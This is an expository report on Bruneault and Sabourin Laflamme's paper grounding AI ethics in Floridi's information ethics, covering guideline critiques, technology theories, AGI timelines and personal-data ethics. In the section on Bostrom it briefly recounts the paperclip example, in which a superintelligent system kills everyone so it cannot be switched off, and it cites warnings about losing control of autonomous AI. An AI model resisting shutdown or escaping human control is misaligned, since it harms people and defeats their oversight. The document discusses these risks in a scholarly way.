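# Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme on information ethics as a framework for AI ethics

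## The paper, its authors and the AI ethics they were answering

AI ethics is the study of how people ought to build, use and restrain artificial intelligence. Writers in the field mostly use moral theories that philosophers developed long before software existed. In 2021 Frédérick Bruneault and Andréane Sabourin Laflamme, two philosophers who teach in Montreal, argued that these theories should at least be revised before anyone applies them to AI. They wanted to base AI ethics on the philosopher Luciano Floridi's information ethics, which judges actions by their effect on informational entities (for Floridi, anything that exists, described as an organised body of information) and on the environment those entities share.

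Their paper appeared in the journal AI & Society (volume 36, number 3, pages 757 to 766), dated 1 September 2021. One library catalogue lists it as Bruneault and Laflamme (2021), *AI Ethics*, omitting "Sabourin" from the second author's surname. The rest of the title is a question about how information ethics can help people avoid "usual conceptual pitfalls". The paper was public before it was assigned to an issue, and PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, listed it as forthcoming with the provisional page numbers 1 to 10.

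Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme (2021) make the same case in French in *Éthique de l'intelligence artificielle et ubiquité sociale des technologies de l'information*, tic&société, volume 15, number 1, pages 159 to 189. The article went online on 20 May 2021 and is free to read. It looks three times as long as the English one partly because its 31 pages include a title page, abstracts in three languages and six pages of references. The abstracts of the two articles match almost sentence for sentence. In both, the authors complain that ethical work on AI stays confined to narrow areas of application, and promise to sort the main approaches and pick the most promising. They name their choice, Floridi, only in the English abstract, though the French one has the keyword "information" as a clue.

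The reference lists mostly overlap too. Only the French list includes Thilo Hagendorff's critique of AI guidelines, while Frank Pasquale's book *The Black Box Society* and two papers by Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio on how people talk about AI appear only in the English one. The English abstract also has an odd phrase about "social mediations and modes of reproduction", which makes more sense next to the theme of the French journal's issue, algorithmic logic and the reproduction of society. This weakly suggests that the two texts were developed together.

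In 2021, both authors taught philosophy at Collège André-Laurendeau, a Quebec college that students attend between secondary school and university. Bruneault, a specialist in the foundations of ethics, was also an associate professor at the media school of the Université du Québec à Montréal (UQAM), where he belonged to a research group on information and everyday surveillance. Sabourin Laflamme worked on the ethics of technology and on law. The title page of *Former à l’éthique de l’IA en enseignement supérieur* (Bruneault, Sabourin Laflamme and Mondoux, February 2022) lists UQAM as an affiliation for her too.

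### Four levels of ethics and three classical theories

The field they were writing about had little settled structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* describes it as a very young part of applied ethics, with few well-established issues and no authoritative overviews. The field's youth may not fully explain this, since Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, still placed it at the very beginning of becoming a standardised discipline, with an association for its practitioners and occasional summer schools.

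In the French article, Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme begin with one symptom of this disorder: people writing on AI move between four levels of ethics, usually without distinguishing them. They name the levels without defining them, so an example may help. Suppose a hospital buys a program that ranks patients for treatment. Professional ethics is about what the engineers and doctors owe to others because of their occupations, and it usually produces a code of conduct. Applied ethics is about the practice itself, such as whether a hospital may rank patients this way at all. Normative ethics is the search for the general standard behind any such answer, that is, what makes an act right or wrong. Metaethics is the study of what moral claims are and whether any of them can be true.

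Three families of theory dominate the normative level. A consequentialist would judge the ranking program by its results, such as the number of lives it saves. A deontologist starts from duties and rights, and might object to ranking patients who never agreed to it even if more of them survive. A virtue ethicist starts from character and asks what an honest and fair-minded doctor would do with the program. The paper calls these theories "classical". Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme complain that writers on AI either assume one of them without discussion or blend several that may be incompatible.

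### The guidelines of 2018 to 2020

Much of the AI ethics that people encountered in those years came as lists of principles. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found 84 such documents, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies had written 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for 34, while Africa and South America had no documents of their own. The list includes the Montreal Declaration, which was local to Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme. The count depends on the search criteria. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, a document had to come from an institution, mention AI or a related notion in its title or description, express a moral preference for some course of action, and be in English, German, French, Italian or Greek. The search therefore excluded anything available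 only in Chinese or Spanish.

Jobin and colleagues found that the 84 documents often named the same principles but disagreed on what they mean, why they matter, whom and what they apply to, and how to carry them out. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all of them, and solidarity appeared in only six. On responsibility, some issuers named developers as the responsible party and others named institutions or the whole industry, and they disagreed about whether an AI system could itself be accountable in the way a person is. Some of the recommendations are also in tension, since developers are supposed to gather larger and more varied datasets to reduce bias while giving individuals more control over their data.

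A count like this can't show whether any of the documents changed what people did, which was the question for two critics the French article cites.

*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, by Mittelstadt (2019) of the Oxford Internet Institute, compared AI development with medicine. The comparison is natural because many lists of AI principles closely resemble the four principles of medical ethics: respect people's autonomy, do good, avoid harm, and be just. Those principles have some effect in medicine, which Mittelstadt attributes to four other things that medicine has and AI development lacks.

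- Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe the patient a fiduciary duty, meaning a duty to put that person's interests first. AI companies and their employees owe theirs to shareholders, and nobody occupies the patient's place.
- Medicine has a long professional history, with standards that doctors revised after terrible failures (the Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on human beings). Software developers come from many backgrounds and have no comparable account of what a good developer is.
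- Hospitals have tested ways of turning a principle into a daily rule, such as ethics committees and past cases. For AI, each step from "be fair" to a design requirement needs its own justification, and agreement on the principle doesn't supply it.
- A negligent doctor can lose a licence or face a malpractice claim. In most places a software engineer needs no licence, so expulsion from a professional body doesn't end a career.

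Mittelstadt's point about language matters more for what Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme went on to do. Words like "fairness" and "dignity" name what philosophers call essentially contested concepts, meaning that people can sincerely and reasonably disagree about what they require. People who disagree can all sign a list that uses such words, because the conflict only shows when someone has to build a system. On this view, the convergence that Jobin and colleagues measured is partly due to vagueness.

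Hagendorff (2019) was blunter about results in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, concluding that guidelines most often do not affect decisions in AI and machine learning. He compared 21 major guidelines and found that privacy, accountability and fairness each appeared in 17. He observed that engineers already have technical fixes for these topics or can imagine some. Only one guideline covered the social and ecological harms of AI, such as low-paid data labelling and energy use.

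His main evidence is an experiment by McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to make a series of ethical decisions on matters like user data and honesty towards customers, after showing some of them the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics. Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to any decision in either group. This is good evidence that reading a code does little, but much weaker evidence against codes as such, since showing someone a document before a questionnaire is a very mild intervention. Mittelstadt cites a more useful meta-analysis, in which simply having a code made no detectable difference to unethical conduct, but codes did make a difference where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them.

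Martin (2021), writing from another Quebec college, was harsher. *L’éthique de l’intelligence artificielle, ou la misère de la philosophie 2.0* calls AI ethics a discourse of legitimation that makes the technology socially acceptable without offering real protection. Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme don't go that far. They treat the political criticism of AI as an essential part of the subject and say that it deserved a full section of the French article, but that they lacked the space.

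### Lists of principles as a symptom

Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme see the lists of AI ethics guidelines as a symptom of applying inherited moral theory to AI without asking whether it still fits. Their French article criticises the lists themselves in a single sentence, as general principles that nobody has ranked or examined much and that are hard to put into practice, citing Hagendorff and Mittelstadt. Objecting to lists as such would have been awkward, since Floridi himself was the first author of AI4People, one of the 84 documents.

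Mittelstadt and Hagendorff, the two critics Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme cite, only partly support that diagnosis. At least the first and last of Mittelstadt's four gaps are institutional, and a better moral theory would not close them. His remedies include independent auditing, licences for developers of high-risk systems, and an ethics of businesses as well as of individuals. He also expects deep moral disagreement to persist and thinks people should welcome it, so he does not seem to want a new unifying theory. Hagendorff does think the theory is part of the problem. He classes the guidelines as deontological, a set of fixed rules for developers to tick off, and wants to add virtue ethics, with more attention to the character and courage of the people who build the systems. But virtue ethics is one of the three classical theories. Neither critic supplies the further argument Bruneault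 and Sabourin Laflamme would need to conclude from the guidelines' failure that the classical theories need rethinking.

At about the same time, in March 2021, Bester and Fischer reconsidered how information ethics relates to the newer ethics of AI in *The Essential Relationship between Information Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*. They used "information ethics" to mean an academic discipline with a long history, whereas Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme use it to mean one theory, Floridi's.

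### The argument in outline

Narrow AI, also called weak AI, performs particular tasks, such as translating a text or recognising a face, while general AI would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as an average person. Hagendorff reported that none of the 21 guidelines he reviewed discussed the danger of a malevolent general AI. That seems too strong, since the OpenAI Charter, which is on his list, is entirely about general AI. In the French article, Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme considered the systems of their day narrow and did not expect general AI in the near future. That judgement dates from 2021, and part of their case depends on it.

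Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme, writing in French, argue that disagreements about AI ethics are mainly disagreements about technology. On the substantialist view, at one extreme, technology develops by its own necessity and people can only prepare for what is coming. On the instrumentalist view, at the other, technology is neutral and only its use has moral value. Few writers hold either view outright, but both influence the more moderate positions. Nearly everyone applies the classical moral theories to AI unrevised, a habit they call "ethics as usual". They reject it because those theories have well-known limits and because information technology is now part of all social life. A satisfactory AI ethics would therefore have to avoid both extremes, stay close to the systems that exist, place its questions in their social and political setting, and rework the classical theories. They conclude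 that Floridi's information ethics does all of this, since it starts from whatever an action affects and can be applied to groups and whole societies as well as to individuals.

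## How the paper sorts AI ethics: Bostrom, the Montreal Declaration and the Moral Machine

Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme argue that people who disagree about AI ethics mostly disagree about technology. To sort these disagreements, they borrow a distinction from *The new AI spring*, an opinion column by the Quebec philosopher Jocelyn Maclure (Maclure, 2020). On an inflationary view, AI ethics is mainly about the long-term risks and benefits of general AI, while on a deflationary view it is mainly about the systems people already build and use.

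In the French article, Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme treat "inflationary" and "deflationary" as relative terms. Someone who worries about mass unemployment is inflationary compared with a specialist in biased hiring software, but deflationary compared with someone who worries about human extinction. They then place the substantialist view (technology develops by necessity) at one end of the scale and the instrumentalist view (technology is a neutral tool) at the other.

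### The formula P = E + T

Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme write a position in AI ethics as P = E + T, where E is the part that comes from moral theory, T is the part that comes from a view of technology, and the plus sign only means "together with". They claim that T, far more than E, determines where a position falls on the line. Changing T while keeping the same ethics gives a very different position, P′ = E + T′.

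Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme don't sort the field into the familiar camps of consequentialists, deontologists and virtue ethicists, because people's priorities also depend on what they expect from the technology. Two utilitarians both want the best consequences for everyone, but the one who expects general AI within ten years will want to work on controlling it, while the one who thinks it a fantasy will work on hiring software. A utilitarian and a Kantian who agree about the technology may well work on the same problems.

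The political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) come to a similar conclusion about forecasts in *Making AI Inevitable*. They argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society rest on beliefs about history and technological change, which technical expertise can't settle. They also treat whether the change would be good as a separate question. The same separation explains why Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme can put people who dread general AI and people who long for it at the same end of their line.

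But E matters more than the formula suggests. Maclure and Saint-Pierre (2018), in *Le nouvel âge de l'intelligence artificielle*, wrote that the prospect of machines dominating the world and wiping out humanity was too improbable to be central to ethical and legal thinking. That judgement depends partly on E. Suppose two people agree that the chance of extinction is one in a thousand. With eight billion people alive, that is eight million expected deaths, and a utilitarian might well make the risk central, especially if future generations count too. Someone who gives priority to duties toward people already harmed by existing systems would not. The two agree on T but differ on E, so they end up far apart on the line. T may still explain most of the disagreement in practice, but Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme give no evidence, such as a count of positions, that it does.

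### Bostrom and the inflationary end

Their main example of inflationary thinking is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) is about machines far more intelligent than people. Bostrom worries that such a machine might pursue its goal too rigidly. In his best-known example, which Maclure and Saint-Pierre retell, a system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible kills everyone, because people might switch it off and because it can use their atoms.

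Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme call this end of the debate "panic or deliverance" because it is about whether to fear general AI or welcome it as a release from the limits of human life. They think both reactions rest on the assumptions of transhumanism, a movement that wants to use technology to overcome human biology. This fits the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects people to merge with machines. It doesn't obviously fit the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom they also cite, since a person can fear losing control of a machine without wanting to overcome human biology.

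The substantialist position requires both a belief that general AI is coming and determinism, the view that nobody can prevent it. For the determinism, Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme rely on one sentence of Bostrom's, quoted from the French translation, which says that if scientific and technological efforts do not cease, people will eventually do everything that is technologically possible. Bostrom calls this a conjecture. The French article introduces it as an implication of the "conjoncture", or present state, of technological development, which may be only a slip but makes the conjecture look like a fact.

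The sentence also begins with "if", so it describes what happens when people keep trying and leaves open that they might stop. In the same chapter Bostrom recommends slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the protection comes first. That advice would be pointless if technology developed independently of human decisions. Fisher and Severini accordingly class Bostrom as a "weak" believer in transformation, who thinks it likely, and keep the "strong" label for people like Kurzweil, who has called the merger of human and machine intelligence humanity's "destiny".

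There is some case for calling Bostrom a determinist. If nobody can realistically avoid building superintelligent machines, a claim about what happens if they are built is close to an unconditional prediction, and the science fiction author Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that competition would drive people to build them whatever the danger. Fisher and Severini also suspect that the forecasts in Bostrom's book make it imply inevitability. Bostrom rejects Kurzweil's arguments and relies on surveys of experts, but about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the pollsters, and people who answer questions about general AI probably take the idea seriously already. This is a fair reason to doubt his dates, but it doesn't make him a determinist, and Kurzweil would have been a much better example of one.

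### The Declaration and the Moral Machine

The Université de Montréal published the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence in December 2018. It has ten principles: well-being, autonomy, privacy, solidarity, democratic participation, equity, diversity, prudence, responsibility and sustainable development. Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme count it as deflationary, along with the rest of the 84 guidelines that Jobin and colleagues collected. That seems right, because the principles are for systems that people are building and selling, and because Maclure himself sat on the scientific committee, according to the Federation for the Humanities and Social Sciences' *Jocelyn Maclure* page.

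The Moral Machine, their other well-known case, was a website from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that showed visitors a self-driving car about to crash and asked whom it should spare. The possible victims differed in number, in age, in social status and in other respects. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) reported 40 million decisions in ten languages from millions of people in 233 countries and territories. The set-up is a version of the trolley problem, the philosophers' puzzle about whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five.

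According to Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme, deflationary views like these lean towards the instrumentalist end, which they call "malevolence or beneficence" because everything there depends on whether users mean well. They trace this position to classical liberalism and its concern for individual rights. They agree that privacy and protection from discrimination matter a great deal, but they object to the instrumentalist's assumption that people fully control their tools and their own thoughts, and are not shaped by social and technical conditions. Instrumentalists rely heavily on consent because they assume that such people can look after their own interests. This is a problem when people accept long terms of service just to read a newspaper.

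It is less clear that anyone they cite believes technology is neutral. The Declaration's demands cover the development of AI as well as its use. Under autonomy, it warns developers against creating dependence by capturing people's attention, and under equity, it calls for AI development to help end domination based on power, wealth or knowledge. Someone who thought only the user's purpose mattered would have no reason to write either. A separate criticism is that the Declaration may be too cautious, because it mostly sets conditions for AI's arrival and says less about whether people should want it.

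The Moral Machine fits even worse. It presents a decision that engineers would have to build into the car before anybody gets in, so the passenger's intentions hardly matter. Awad and colleagues also found that answers varied with social conditions. In more unequal countries, for example, people showed a stronger preference for sparing characters of high status. A better criticism would be that the website leaves the car and the road unquestioned and treats ethics as adding up individual choices.

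Maclure and Saint-Pierre are the clearest deflationists, and they say that algorithms can absorb the values of their programmers, often without the programmers noticing. In one of their examples, a program translating from a language with genderless pronouns used "he" for a doctor and "she" for a nurse. This could happen without anyone using the program with bad intentions.

Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme say that few people hold either extreme view in its pure form, so they could accept all of this. But their argument shifts when they introduce the Moral Machine as a deflationary project and then, two pages later, cite it among the problems that occupy an instrumentalist.

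### Two questions on one line

A better classification was available in Feenberg's (2003) *What Is Philosophy of Technology?*, a lecture to students in Japan. Feenberg sorts theories of technology by whether people can decide how technology develops and whether it is neutral or carries values of its own. If people can't decide how it develops, he calls technology autonomous, meaning that inventors follow laws of development they can't change, not that technology builds itself.

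| | Technology is autonomous | People control technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology is neutral** | Determinism | Instrumentalism |
| **Technology carries values** | Substantivism | Critical theory |

Feenberg explains the difference between the rows by comparing money with religion. Money seems at first to serve any way of life, while a religion is a way of life and excludes others. A determinist thinks technology is like money because, although it advances by itself, it increases efficiency, which serves basic human needs. A substantivist thinks technology is like religion because a society that adopts modern technology becomes devoted to efficiency and power and loses its older values.

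Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme describe their substantialist position as technological determinism, which merges the two boxes on the left, determinism and substantivism. This is partly understandable. Martin, summarising Feenberg in French, notes that determinists and substantivists both see progress as automatic and as following a single track, and that they differ over whether it leads to happiness or to domination, which is close to "deliverance or panic". Feenberg also uses only two theories in an earlier book that Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme cite, *Critical Theory of Technology*. He complains there that instrumental and substantive theories share a "take it or leave it" attitude, since neither gives people a way to change technology itself.

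The merger still causes trouble, because a determinist believes that technology is neutral, and in the paper neutrality marks the opposite end of the line. Martin, for example, accuses AI ethicists of an instrumentalist view of technology, and also of presenting the progress of AI as inevitable and only setting limits on it afterwards. If he is right, they belong in Feenberg's category of determinism, but on a single line they would have to stand at both ends.

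The line also has no place for Feenberg's fourth category, critical theory, which holds that technology carries values and that people could choose different ones. The Declaration's warning about attention-capturing design and the translation example both seem to belong there. Critical theory is close to the position Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme want for themselves. They describe that position as a midpoint between two extremes, but a person doesn't reach it by partly accepting determinism.

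### "Ethics as usual" and the three conditions

Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme argue that the opposition between instrumentalists and substantialists is partly an illusion. Instrumentalists justify their position by pointing to the substantialists' speculation, and substantialists justify theirs by pointing to how little instrumentalists think AI will change. The two philosophers think each side is right about the other, so neither has much reason to change its position. Both sides also leave E unchanged, which is what Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme mean by "ethics as usual".

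The three classical theories conflict, so "Leave E alone" must mean that nobody revises them, not that everyone has the same ethics. Even that is too sweeping. Maclure and Saint-Pierre, for example, ask who is responsible when a self-driving car kills someone: the engineers, the people who prepared the data, the manufacturer, the owner or the government. They say the answer may require a new conception of moral and legal responsibility. They also doubt that programmers can make a machine ethical by giving it values, because general values don't settle what to do in a new situation. They follow Aristotle in thinking that a decision-maker needs practical wisdom for that.

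From the two complaints, about T and about E, Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme derive three conditions for a satisfactory AI ethics:

1. It avoids both extremes and is reasonably deflationary.
2. It places the ethical questions in the social and political setting of societies where information technology is everywhere.
3. It rethinks the classical moral theories, brings them up to date and explains its own foundations coherently.

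Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme say that several recent positions meet the first condition and a good number of those meet the second, but that few people even try to meet the third. They believe Floridi's information ethics meets all the conditions, so the third is the main one that sets it apart.

It is also the condition with the weakest support. They say that the limits of the classical theories are well known and much older than AI, and that they can't go over the debates again. But limits that old are a reason to revise moral theory in general, and AI is just one more case where they appear. The reason that does concern technology comes from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued in 1979 that ethics had to change because technology had so greatly extended the reach of human action. His argument is serious, but it supports an ethics that takes account of distant and future effects, and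 a consequentialist would say that consequentialism already does.

### If general AI is coming after all

The phrase "reasonably deflationary" in the first condition depends on the forecast that general AI was not coming soon, for which Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme cited books from 1999 and 2015. As part of the deflationary case, they say that researchers had given up trying to reproduce the human mind with explicit rules and symbols. This is weak evidence, because their definition of general AI, which comes from Bostrom, is only about performance in human jobs, and a machine could do those jobs without resembling a mind.

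Maclure and Saint-Pierre had given better reasons, while admitting that a full case would need more space. They argued that a scenario isn't likely just because someone can imagine it. Machine learning finds correlations in data, and they found it hard to see how this could produce autonomous agents that care about their own survival. They also doubted that general intelligence could exist without a body, emotions and social relations. To show how far machines were from general intelligence, they cited the computer scientist Hector Levesque's question of whether a crocodile could run a steeplechase. The software of the time responded with sports teams called Crocodiles or Gators. The example has dated badly, since chatbots have handled questions like it for years.

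Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal computer scientist who helped to develop modern machine learning, is the hardest person to place in the paper's sorting. Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme cite his 2019 paper with Sasha Luccioni, *On the Morality of Artificial Intelligence*, as echoing the deflationary view. In May 2023 he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI. That July he told a US Senate committee that human-level AI, which he had once thought decades or even centuries away, might be only years or a couple of decades off. In August he organised a public discussion of the risks in Montreal, with Maclure on the panel. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) warned that humans could irreversibly lose control of autonomous systems.

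In one way, this is good evidence for P = E + T. Bengio's moral theory doesn't seem to have changed, but his forecast did, and that moved him from one side of Maclure's distinction to the other. He didn't become a substantialist, though. He has campaigned for regulation and for research into safer designs, which only makes sense if people can still affect what happens. So T has at least two parts, a forecast about what AI will be able to do and a view about whether people can steer it, and either can change without the other. Maclure kept the label, at least for a while. McGill University's *Jocelyn Maclure* page lists a lecture he called "A Deflationary yet Cautionary View".

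Forecasts of when general AI will arrive remain far apart. *It's Soon* (Free Press Journal, October 2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, expects it within two to three years. By general AI, he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026), the median forecasts, assuming it arrives this century, were 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction.

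These forecasts are for different milestones. The institute's is an AI that beats professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is much harder than matching an average person in most jobs. A system could therefore meet Bostrom's definition years before it met the institute's. Hassabis co-founded a company that is trying to build the AI he predicts, though he presumably knows more than most people about its progress. Even so, 2047 is within the working life of today's students, and it is no longer reasonable to base an ethics on the assumption that general AI is not in prospect.

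Someone can accept this without moving to the inflationary end. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this leads to superintelligence. They recommend reforming institutions and making society better able to absorb shocks. Their position avoids both of the extremes that Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme describe, and it is social and political, but it doesn't depend on a new moral theory. This suggests that a person can satisfy the first two conditions while ignoring the third.

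If the premise fails, Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme can no longer say that inflationists misunderstand the AI people are actually developing, which was their reason for treating the control of general AI as a mainly sensational topic. They would also have to drop the word "deflationary" from their first condition, but they could keep its rejection of inevitability, which never depended on a date. The second condition becomes more pressing, since a more capable technology gives more power to whoever owns it. The third still needs a separate argument, and general AI might help to supply one. For example, it is harder to decide with the classical theories whether people could wrong such a system than whether a hiring program is fair. Anyone using information ethics, which starts from whatever an action affects, would have to answer that question too.

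## Floridi's information ethics applied to AI and personal data

Floridi's theory implies that people could wrong a general AI. In *The Ethics of Information*, Floridi (2013) gives some moral worth to everything that exists, and the most to whatever can understand the world and deliberately take care of it. His examples of this highest rank are human beings, "full-AI agents", extraterrestrial minds, angels and gods. A sufficiently capable machine would therefore have much the same standing as a person, while a pocket calculator would have very little. In *The History of AI Rights Research*, Harris (2022) lists Floridi's theory among the influences on academic research into machine rights.

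Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme, whose French article relies heavily on this book, are more cautious about machines. They leave room for a special and perhaps absolute status for human beings, who both create and understand meaning. But earlier they follow Floridi in saying that people are no longer the only ones who produce meaning, because they have built machines that create and manipulate information. The special status must then depend on understanding alone, and they don't explain how to tell whether a machine understands meaning.

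### The infosphere and everything in it

Floridi presents information technology as the latest in a series of blows to human self-importance. Copernicus moved the Earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin took away humanity's separate place among living things, and Freud cast doubt on whether people fully control their own minds. In the "fourth revolution", people learn that they, like machines they have made, are informational beings. Floridi calls the whole environment of such beings and their relations the infosphere, by analogy with the biosphere. It includes forests and married couples as well as websites.

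Floridi thinks that rich societies have recently come to depend on managing information in a new way. For example, a bank clerk in 1900 recorded payments made in cash, whereas a bank today makes the payment by changing the record. Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme conclude that an ethics of AI has to cover this whole information environment, because people's online and offline lives are no longer separate.

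Philosophers call whatever receives an action its "patient". Floridi's ethics is patient-oriented, so he asks what people ought to respect or improve before he asks what kind of person to be or which rule to follow. The French article contrasts this with virtue ethics, which starts from the agent, and with consequentialism and deontology, which start from the act. The contrast is a little too sharp, because utilitarians already count the pleasure and pain of everyone an action affects. The larger difference is that Floridi also gives moral weight to things that cannot feel.

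Floridi's example is a boy who breaks the windscreens of abandoned cars in a dump that nobody visits. Nobody wants the cars and the boy enjoys himself, so a utilitarian has trouble explaining what is wrong. Floridi thinks most people would still mildly disapprove, and he explains this by saying that even a wrecked car has some small claim not to be smashed. A virtue ethicist could also explain the disapproval by saying the boy is learning to enjoy destruction.

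The cars also illustrate Floridi's concern for built environments. He wants people to look after both nature and what people make, whereas many environmental ethicists set the two against each other. Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme add that earlier generations built much of what people now live in, and that later generations will have to live among the systems people build today.

Describing something requires choosing which of its features to consider, and Floridi calls this choice a level of abstraction. An architect and an accountant can describe the same house differently without either being wrong, because they have different purposes. Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme use the idea to assess AI's effects on individuals, relationships, groups, societies and generations. This is useful, but it treats Floridi's levels somewhat like a scale of sizes, although he says they rarely form a hierarchy.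 A consequentialist could also assess effects on groups without adopting the rest of Floridi's theory.

### Four principles and a word from physics

Floridi sums up people's duties in four principles, which he numbers from zero:

0. Do not cause informational entropy.
1. Prevent it.
2. Remove it.
3. Promote the flourishing of informational entities and of the whole infosphere.

Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme say Floridi's four principles were inspired by the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, while Floridi compares them to the principles of medical ethics. Breaking a lower-numbered principle deserves more blame, so causing damage is worse than failing to improve things. An action earns unqualified approval only if it causes no entropy and satisfies at least one of the other three principles. Floridi admits that most actions people call good don't meet this standard,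 because they do some damage even though they leave the infosphere better overall.

"Entropy" is a misleading word for what Floridi means. In physics, entropy measures how mixed-up a system is, and the higher it is, the less of the system's energy is available for use. In Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, it measures how uncertain a receiver is before a message arrives, so a fair coin has more entropy than a biased one. Neither quantity depends on what a message means or whether it matters.

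Floridi uses "entropy" to mean any destruction of an entity, or any corruption that takes away some of its properties. He says this is "most emphatically" not the physicists' or engineers' concept. If someone wipes a disk of family photographs by writing a zero in every position, the contents become perfectly predictable, so their entropy in Shannon's sense is zero. Floridi would say that entropy has increased, because the photographs no longer exist.

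The French article, citing the mathematician Norbert Wiener, says that Floridi borrowed the concept of entropy from thermodynamics by way of cybernetics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Wiener used the term in the physicist's sense and Floridi does not, a difference that a reader of the article could easily miss. Floridi's usage avoids an obvious objection, that nobody could obey a rule against increasing entropy because every living thing increases it in the physical sense, but it also lacks a unit of measurement.

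Floridi did once look for something more exact. In *Entropy as Evil in Information Ethics*, a 1999 article, he and Sanders proposed a formal ordering of states by their entropy and defined evil actions as those that move the world up the ordering. They limited this to cyberspace. The last principle in the section *Entropy-based Information Ethics* called for increasing the quantity, quality and variety of information. The 2013 version dropped the demand for quantity, which is an improvement now that a program can produce endless worthless text. By then, Floridi had also become increasingly sceptical that quantities could play more than a conceptual role in solving moral problems.

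### Personal data: kidnapping or theft?

The main example in the French article is privacy. Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme follow Floridi in arguing that if people are informational beings, data about them are part of what they are, and using the data against them is more like kidnapping. They therefore reject the common description of unwanted data collection as theft, which implies that personal data are property.

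Floridi gives three reasons for rejecting the property view:

- It doesn't cover unwanted information that other people force on someone, such as junk mail or, at the extreme, brainwashing. He counts these as breaches of privacy too.
- It doesn't explain how a camera can invade someone's privacy in a public street, where anybody may look. Trespassing makes no sense in a public place, but kidnapping is a crime anywhere.
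- A thief deprives the owner of something, while a person whose data someone copies still has them.

Floridi also wants a strong presumption in favour of privacy, though he allows some negotiation. He rejects the view that privacy matters only because losing it causes harm. On that view, a government could override privacy whenever the benefits were large enough. He thinks the "my" in "my data" works as it does in "my body", not as in "my car".

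Consent permits less if data are part of a person than if they are her property. If they are property, clicking "I agree" transfers them to a new owner, who can use them as he likes. Consenting to the use of data that are part of her is more like agreeing to an operation. The consent covers one purpose, and a long form that she never read is poor evidence of it. Floridi doesn't say this explicitly, but it fits his description of privacy as immunity from unknown or undesired changes to one's identity. It also fits the French article's criticism that instrumentalists rely too much on consent.

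More radically, Floridi suggests that selling some kinds of personal data, even one's own, may one day be illegal, just as selling a kidney is. Other data are "dead" and could be sold, as hair can. He uses the Geneva Convention of 1949 as a rough test, under which a prisoner of war need give only a name, rank, date of birth and serial number. By that test, a shop could presumably buy a customer's date of birth but perhaps not her full search history.

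The comparison with kidnapping also has problems. A kidnapper takes a person away, but someone who copies her medical file leaves her where she was, so Floridi's third argument against the comparison with theft applies to kidnapping too. He also writes of "cloning" an identity, which is closer to what happens. And kidnapping requires a lack of consent, so this comparison gives no reason to stop willing people from selling their data, though the comparison with organs does.

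Floridi also leaves unclear which data make up a person. He admits that he has no full answer and says that people can recognise a wave without knowing which drops of water belong to it. He tentatively suggests asking whether someone could work back from the data to the individual, as with fingerprints or DNA. A credit card number would probably pass this test, yet he says elsewhere that such numbers are mere labels and not part of anyone's identity. A love of jazz would fail because millions of people share it, though it may reveal much more about who somebody is. Lawmakers would need a better test before they could ban any sales of personal data.

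### The four principles and a recommendation algorithm

Bruneault and Sabourin Laflamme propose judging each AI system by whether it promotes flourishing or causes entropy, but they don't apply the four principles to a particular system. In an example invented for this report, a video site uses an algorithm to choose what each viewer sees next, with the aim of keeping people watching.

Some cases are easy to judge, and anyone with ordinary moral views would probably agree with the verdicts. If the site secretly sends viewers' histories to advertisers with names attached, it breaks the rule against causing entropy, at least if a viewing history is part of a person. If the algorithm has labelled a man a gambler because his brother used his account, the site should correct the label, which removes entropy. Engineers who test a change on a few volunteers before releasing it prevent entropy, and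 a recommendation that helps someone learn the guitar promotes flourishing.

Floridi's theory does lead to a different verdict in one kind of case. Suppose the site deletes videos that the algorithm never recommends, including the only recording of a dead folk singer, and that nobody would ever have watched it again. A utilitarian would have no objection, but Floridi would object mildly, for the sake of the recording itself. Since storage is cheap, that objection might be enough to save it.

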